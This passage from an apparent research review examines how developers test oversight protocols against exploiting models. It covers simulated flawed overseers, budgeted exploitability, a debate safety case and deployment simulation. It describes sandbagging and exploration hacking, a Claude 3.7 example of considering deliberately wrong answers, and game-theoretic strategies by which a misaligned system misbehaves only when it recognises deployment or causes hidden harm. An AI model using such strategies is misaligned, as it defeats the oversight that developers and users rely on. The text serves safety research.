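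| Critique | Biased | 2.60 | 2.40 | 1.90 | 2.12 |

With a negligent overseer and the basic protocol, the overseer gave a model trained only for approval a score of 4.22, but its true score was 2.78, an overestimate of 1.44 points. With the adversarial incentive, the overestimate grew to 2.27 points, because the true score fell by 1.05 while the overseer's score fell by only 0.22. A tester who had trained a model only for approval would have missed more than a third of this larger overestimate.

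A weaker incentive was enough when the overseer was easy to exploit. Even when the overseer ignored just one bad word, an incentive of 0.375 lowered the true score by about 0.65 and the overseer's score by only about 0.05. In consultancy, the effect was visible only with both a larger flaw and an incentive of 0.75.

Consultancy removed the effect of laziness, because the overseer no longer had to look for good words. The critique protocol also removed the effect of negligence, because the critic found the dangerous bad words. Neither protocol helped with bias, which affects the comparison that the overseer still has to make. With a flawless overseer, the true score was lower in consultancy (3.11) and with critiques (2.95) than in the basic protocol (3.29), although the first two had twice as many training steps.

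A simple search found worse exploits than the trained models did. For each game, it drew only eight random clues, worked out the best list of words to go with each, and kept a clue with the highest reward. In consultancy with a negligent overseer and an incentive of 0.75, the true score was 1.09 with the search and 2.35 with the trained model. The overseer judged 12% of the search's clues correctly, compared with 67% of the model's. Against trained models, consultancy had looked much safer than the basic protocol, but against the search the two were about equally exploitable. The researchers suspect that the search exploited random quirks in how the guesser measures similarity.

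Simulated overseers are useful because testers know exactly which flaws they have. Testers can check whether an adversarial incentive exposes a flaw, whether a protocol removes it, and how much a given training method misses. Simulated overseers also take few resources to query and aren't affected by fatigue, so researchers can compare many combinations of flaws and protocols.

However, the match between protocols and flaws followed from how the researchers wrote the programs. When a protocol covered a flaw, the overseer never carried out the faulty step, so its verdicts matched those of a flawless overseer. The researchers could have known this without running the training. Whether critiques would help a careless person in the same way depends on whether that person fails to notice problems or misjudges them once someone points them out.

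False criticism also could not make the simulated overseers reject a good clue. Each overseer judged a critique by comparing two similarities, and the only error in that comparison made bad words seem less dangerous than they were. In the mathematics debates of Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, false criticism was the main problem once a critic had learned to win.

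## From an exploitability estimate to a claim of safety

An exploitability test measures what one opponent gained against a protocol. A developer deciding whether to deploy an AI system needs to know what that system could gain. To get from "our strongest exploiter gained little" to "this AI system will gain little in deployment", the developer needs four premises:

1. The exploiter was at least as capable as the system.
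2. The exploiter tried as hard as it could.
3. The test matched deployment.
4. The proxy failure in the test was no harder to hide than the real failure.

Let G(m, s, f) be the most that model m could gain in setting s by causing failure f. The argument is then a chain:

$$\begin{aligned} G(\text{system},\text{deployment},\text{real}) &\le G(\text{system},\text{test},\text{real}) \\ &\le G(\text{system},\text{test},\text{proxy}) \\ &\le G(\text{exploiter},\text{test},\text{proxy}) \approx \text{measured gain} \end{aligned}$$

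The first inequality relies on premise 3, the second on premise 4 and the third on premise 1. The final approximation relies on premise 2. The argument doesn't require a true best response, so the conclusion can still follow when the exploiter falls far short of one, as long as the system would do no better than the exploiter.

Each premise can be partly wrong, and the errors multiply. Suppose the exploiter fooled a judge 1% of the time in the test, only half as often as it could have. If deployment offers twice as many opportunities to fool the judge as the test did, and the real failure is 1.5 times as easy to hide, the system could fool the judge 6% of the time.

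### Premise 1: the exploiter was capable enough

Testers can come close to guaranteeing this premise by training the exploiter from the system itself, as Shlegeris and Greenblatt propose. The exploiter then starts with all of the system's knowledge and gets extra training in beating the overseer.

The system may gain advantages after the test, such as new tools, more computing time per task or further training. We cannot tell from general ability scores whether these would help it exploit the protocol, because that is a separate skill. For example, the exploiter that beat the Go program KataGo lost to human amateurs.

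Testers can allow for this by giving the exploiter more resources than the deployed system will have. For example, if the system will submit each piece of work only once, the exploiter might practise thousands of times against a copy of the judge. The developer then has to state what resources the exploiter had and check that the deployed system stays within those limits.

### Exploitability at a budget

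Exploitability at a budget is the most that an opponent with stated compute, knowledge and number of attempts can gain. Let B = (C, K, n) be a budget of compute C, knowledge K and n attempts. If T(B) is the set of strategies that someone could find and carry out within that budget, and ℓ(σ, τ) is the overseer's average loss when the protocol is σ and the opponent uses τ, then

$$L_B(\sigma) = \max_{\tau \in T(B)} \ell(\sigma,\tau)$$

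This quantity is a limited version of the worst-case loss, which is what matters for deployment. Unlike exploitability as defined earlier, it does not subtract the loss under optimal play.

The budget has to cover finding a strategy as well as using it. A 50-word argument that fools a judge takes almost no effort to write out once someone has it, so limiting only the resources spent using a strategy would exclude very little. The number of attempts matters just as much. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, an opponent has about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and about a 63% chance in 1,000.

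For many oversight protocols, exploitability under a limited attack budget is a more useful measure than the unlimited worst case. For any given judge and almost any question, there is probably some text that would fool the judge, so every judge would fail almost totally in the unlimited worst case, as most chess programs do. Setting a budget distinguishes a judge who is fooled by the first bad argument from one who is fooled only after a million attempts. Developers can also control parts of the budget, such as by limiting attempts or keeping copies of the judge away from the system.

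A tester can give an exploiter a stated budget, but not an unlimited one. The result is still only a lower bound on L_B, because using the same budget differently might have found a better attack.

Any such estimate goes out of date. Suppose a tester allows ten times as much compute as the system could use, and the compute needed for a given attack halves every year. That tenfold margin disappears in about 3.3 years, or in just over a year if the compute needed halves every four months. Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight succeeds even less often when the gap in general ability grows beyond the 400 points discussed earlier.

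Knowledge can change faster than compute. Once people had studied the Go exploiter's games, they could beat KataGo without a computer. *Understanding the Limitations of AI Evaluation*, the web page of a research programme, points out that published tests end up in the training data of later models. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 25 experts, concludes that many of the conditions oversight depends on are likely to erode unless developers act to preserve them. A developer should therefore publish the budget with the estimate and test again after a new model, a new tool or a newly published attack.

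### Premise 2: the exploiter tried fully

Training normally strengthens whatever earns reward, and a network trained only to play Go has no reason to lose on purpose. A language model may have much more information about its situation. If its goals differ from the developer's, it might benefit from losing on purpose to make a protocol look safer than it is.

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance in a test. In exploration hacking, a model avoids trying certain well-rewarded strategies during training, so that training cannot reinforce them. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an early example in which Claude 3.7 considered deliberately answering some biology questions wrongly, but decided against it.

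This possibility creates a conflict between the first two premises. A copy of the system is capable enough but may hold back, and a simple search program, which will not hold back, may be less capable than the system. Testers can run both. If the copy gains less than the search program, either its training failed or it was not trying. Planting a known weakness in the protocol, as described earlier, gives another check.

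Shlegeris and Greenblatt expect that developers will be able to get full effort from models through training in most important settings, except where success is extremely rare, because training can reinforce only what a model sometimes tries. They also note that testers do not need the exploiter to succeed if they can estimate how well it would do if it tried, for example by extrapolating from smaller models. Estimating this is easier, but it requires some of the extrapolation that testing the actual model was meant to avoid.

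### The debate safety case

A safety case is a developer's argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The developer trains the agent through prover-estimator debate and runs it in an offline data centre. The agent works on a set of questions for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a research paper. The developer then resets the data centre.

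The case rests on four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, so neither debater could gain much by switching to any other policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate from rising above a somewhat higher limit ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

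For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error does as much harm as possible, and ask how many errors sabotage would require. Suppose the agent takes 200 actions per run, its error rate is 1%, and sabotage requires ten bad actions. If errors are independent, about one run in 25,000 contains ten or more. But an agent could concentrate its errors, making ten in every fifth run and none in the others, with the same average error rate. They rely on the resets to prevent such coordination, but acknowledge that runs might coordinate anyway because they use the same model.

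The first claim has three parts: a suitable pair of models exists, training has settled, and it has settled at an approximate global equilibrium. Diminishing returns from training would be evidence for the second part. Holding back matters most for the third, because debaters that avoid certain arguments could make training settle too early.

Buhl and colleagues deal with this by requiring exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the debaters are not passing up substantial reward. A developer then only has to look for missed reward, without defining or detecting hidden motives. They suggest training a model to predict the returns from further exploration, comparing the debaters with the best of many attempts by a trusted model, and examining the debaters' internal workings. None of these methods yet gives a robust guarantee. Buhl and colleagues call this a major gap and do not consider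 the overall argument strong with current techniques.

Another of their suggestions is very close to an exploitability test. The developer freezes the prover and trains the estimator further against it. If the prover's reward does not fall much, that is evidence the prover was not holding back.

A tester could do the same for each debater in turn. A large gain by the newly trained opponent would refute the claim that training had reached an approximate equilibrium. A small gain would support the claim only as far as the tester trusts the search, and an opponent built from the same model might hold back in the same way.

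Exploitability also has to be measured very precisely. In the earlier example, guaranteeing 95% accuracy in a three-level debate required the players to be within about 0.00004 of equilibrium. If payoffs from single debates have a standard deviation of about 1, measuring their average with a standard error of 0.00002, half that distance, takes about 2.5 billion debates. A realistic test could reveal a large departure from equilibrium, but could not confirm that training had brought the players this close to it.

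Exploitability estimates could also test the second claim, which depends on people judging the final subclaims correctly. Testers would reward an exploiter for wrong answers that the judge accepts. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good enough human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

### Premise 3: the test matched deployment

Shlegeris and Greenblatt want developers to test the model they are about to deploy, on the tasks it will do and with the oversight it will face. Developers would test each use separately, because a coding assistant and a writing assistant can fail in different ways. They would then fix the weaknesses they found and test again. They would repeat this for every new model, so they would not have to predict its behavior from experiments on weaker models, as a lot of AI safety research has to.

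In this approach, the exploiter may detect that it is being tested. Its training rewards it for beating the overseer, so the test measures what it can do rather than how it tends to behave.

Developers can already imitate some deployments closely. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply and has a new model write another. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as evaluations, compared with almost 100% of traditional evaluations. For coding agents, OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses, then tested whether a classifier could tell simulated sessions from real ones. Giving the imitating model access to extra information, such as the original code, raised the simulation's win rate from 11.6% to 49.5%, where 50% would mean the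 classifier did no better than chance.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, 2026) forecasts how often a model will behave badly once it is deployed. The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one message in 200,000. The paper reports that public chat data also gives informative forecasts, so outside testers could use the method without a company's private records. With either data source, the forecasts are about the model's ordinary behaviour. To estimate exploitability, testers would have to run a trained exploiter in the simulated deployment.

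Vojtěch Kovařík, a game theorist at the Czech Technical University in Prague, argues that making tests match deployment will become harder as systems improve. A more capable system responds to more features of its situation, and a test predicts its behaviour only if the tester has reproduced all of them. Suppose the tester gets each feature right with probability 99%, independently of the others. The chance of getting them all right is about 90% for ten features, 37% for 100, and less than 1% for 500. Access to the system's code and weights does not solve this problem, because the tester still has to construct the situation in which to run the system.

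*If this were a test, how much would it cost*, an essay Kovařík co-wrote, applies this to high-stakes work. Such work usually requires a lot of consistent information about the real world, which is hard to fabricate, so a capable system may be able to tell that the situation is genuine. The essay presents testing on real tasks and data as the most promising response. Such a test would still differ from real use, because it has to prevent the real consequences.

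Kovařík and colleagues use a simple game to show why it matters whether a system can recognise tests. A company runs 1,000 tests and, if it sees no misbehaviour, uses the system 10,000 times. A misaligned system that misbehaved at a fixed rate of 1% would almost certainly do so during testing. If the company initially thought the system was as likely to be misaligned as not, it could lower its estimate of that probability to below 1 in 20,000 after seeing no misbehaviour in the tests.

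A strategic system would choose its rate of misbehaviour. If it cannot distinguish tests from real use, remembers nothing between tasks and gains nothing from behaving well, it chooses the probability p that maximises

$$(1-p)^{1000} \times 10{,}000\,p$$

The first factor is its chance of passing every test, and the second is the average number of harmful uses if it passes. Their product is largest at p = 1/1001, which gives a 37% chance of passing and about ten harmful uses after that.

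The company's rule is itself an oversight protocol, so we can calculate its worst-case loss under different assumptions. In the middle row of the table, the system is certain in 1% of real uses that it is in deployment, and otherwise learns nothing.

| What the system can recognise | Its best strategy | Average number of harmful uses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Misbehave with probability 1/1001 every time | 3.7 |
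| 1% of real uses | Misbehave only in those uses | 100 |
| Every test and every real use | Misbehave in every real use | 10,000 |

In the last two rows, the system never misbehaves in a test, so passing any number of tests provides no evidence. In this model, the system only needs to recognise just over one real use in 1,001 for this to happen. *Deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness*, another essay by Kovařík and a collaborator, argues that disguising tests is not enough if a system can sometimes recognise real use. One reader replied that a system might respond to some other feature, such as whether anyone is monitoring it, so evidence that it cannot recognise deployment could give false confidence.

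These calculations concern tests that observe how a system chooses to behave. An exploiter test has to match deployment in fewer respects. The overseer has to act as usual, and the exploiter needs the information and opportunities that the system will have, but it does not need to mistake the test for deployment. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on premise 2. If developers can get full effort from a model that knows it is being tested, it matters much less whether the model recognises the test. Otherwise, they may need tests that the model cannot recognise, which Kovařík expects to become very hard to build.

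Kovařík's argument would partly hold even with full effort, because an exploiter cannot use an attack that depends on private company data unless the test includes that data or a convincing substitute.

### What evidence would separate the two views?

Researchers could track how well each new generation of models distinguishes the best available tests from real use. Models of the same generation should help build the tests, because progress in AI helps with both building tests and recognising them. If recognition stayed near chance over several generations, including on high-stakes tasks, that would favour Shlegeris and Greenblatt's view, whereas improvement despite better tests would favour Kovařík's. OpenAI's results support Shlegeris and Greenblatt's view for today's ordinary work, but Kovařík is mainly concerned with more capable systems and more consequential tasks.

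A convincing test is of little use if nobody can afford to run it. The research programme behind *Understanding the Limitations of AI Evaluation* plans to measure the cost of such a test with a simulated future internet. Its researchers conjecture that building a consistent environment is fundamentally harder than finding one inconsistency in it, but they have not yet formalised or proved this. They also suggest that tasks whose outputs people can verify may remain testable even when the system is strategic.

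A separate experiment could test whether models are making a full effort. Researchers could give models a known ability to exploit a judge, train them to hide it, and ask a second team to recover it without knowing what it was. If the team kept succeeding as the models became more capable, that would support Shlegeris and Greenblatt's confidence in training, while increasingly frequent failures would undermine it even if the tests matched deployment perfectly.

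Developers could also publish an upper limit on the system's gain before deployment, then have experts review a random sample of its real work. OpenAI registered forecasts for 20 kinds of undesired behaviour in this way before releasing GPT-5.4. If exploiter tests repeatedly gave limits that were too low, at least one of the four premises must have failed. Limits that held would be weaker evidence for the premises, because the system might have been able to gain more but not tried to.

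None of this evidence yet settles the question for systems much more capable than today's. Kovařík and colleagues themselves call the evidence that testing will eventually become ineffective "far from conclusive".

### Premise 4: the proxy was no harder to hide

The case for this premise is strongest when the proxy and the real failure require the same difficult step. If the hard part is gaining access to a server, a model that can get in and delete a harmless file could probably also do something worse there. Shlegeris and Greenblatt think such proxies work better for seriously harmful actions than for answers that are merely less helpful than they could have been.

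However, the real failure may leave no obvious trace. Kovařík and colleagues add this possibility to their game as a third action, which harms the company but looks like good behaviour. A misaligned system would then never have a reason to behave well. Suppose hidden harm is a tenth as bad as open misbehaviour and worth a tenth as much to the system. Even if the system cannot tell tests from real use, its best strategy is to cause hidden harm every time. Over 10,000 uses, this does as much damage as 1,000 openly harmful uses, compared with 3.7 when hidden harm was impossible, and running more tests would not reduce the damage.

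A proxy can make some hidden harm visible to the tester while the overseer works as usual, but the tester has to think of that kind of harm first. Shlegeris and Greenblatt accept that their approach requires a reasonably accurate idea of how a model might deceive its overseers. They think people can usually imagine a deception more easily than a model can carry it out, even if the model is somewhat smarter than they are, but expect this advantage to disappear eventually.

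Testers can use several different kinds of proxies and report the exploiter's highest gain across them. They can also compare the proxies with real failures that were discovered later. Suppose an overseer catches 90% of proxy failures but had caught only 60% of the real ones at the time. It then misses real failures four times as often as proxy failures (40% versus 10%). The actual miss rate could be even higher, because the comparison leaves out real failures that nobody has discovered.
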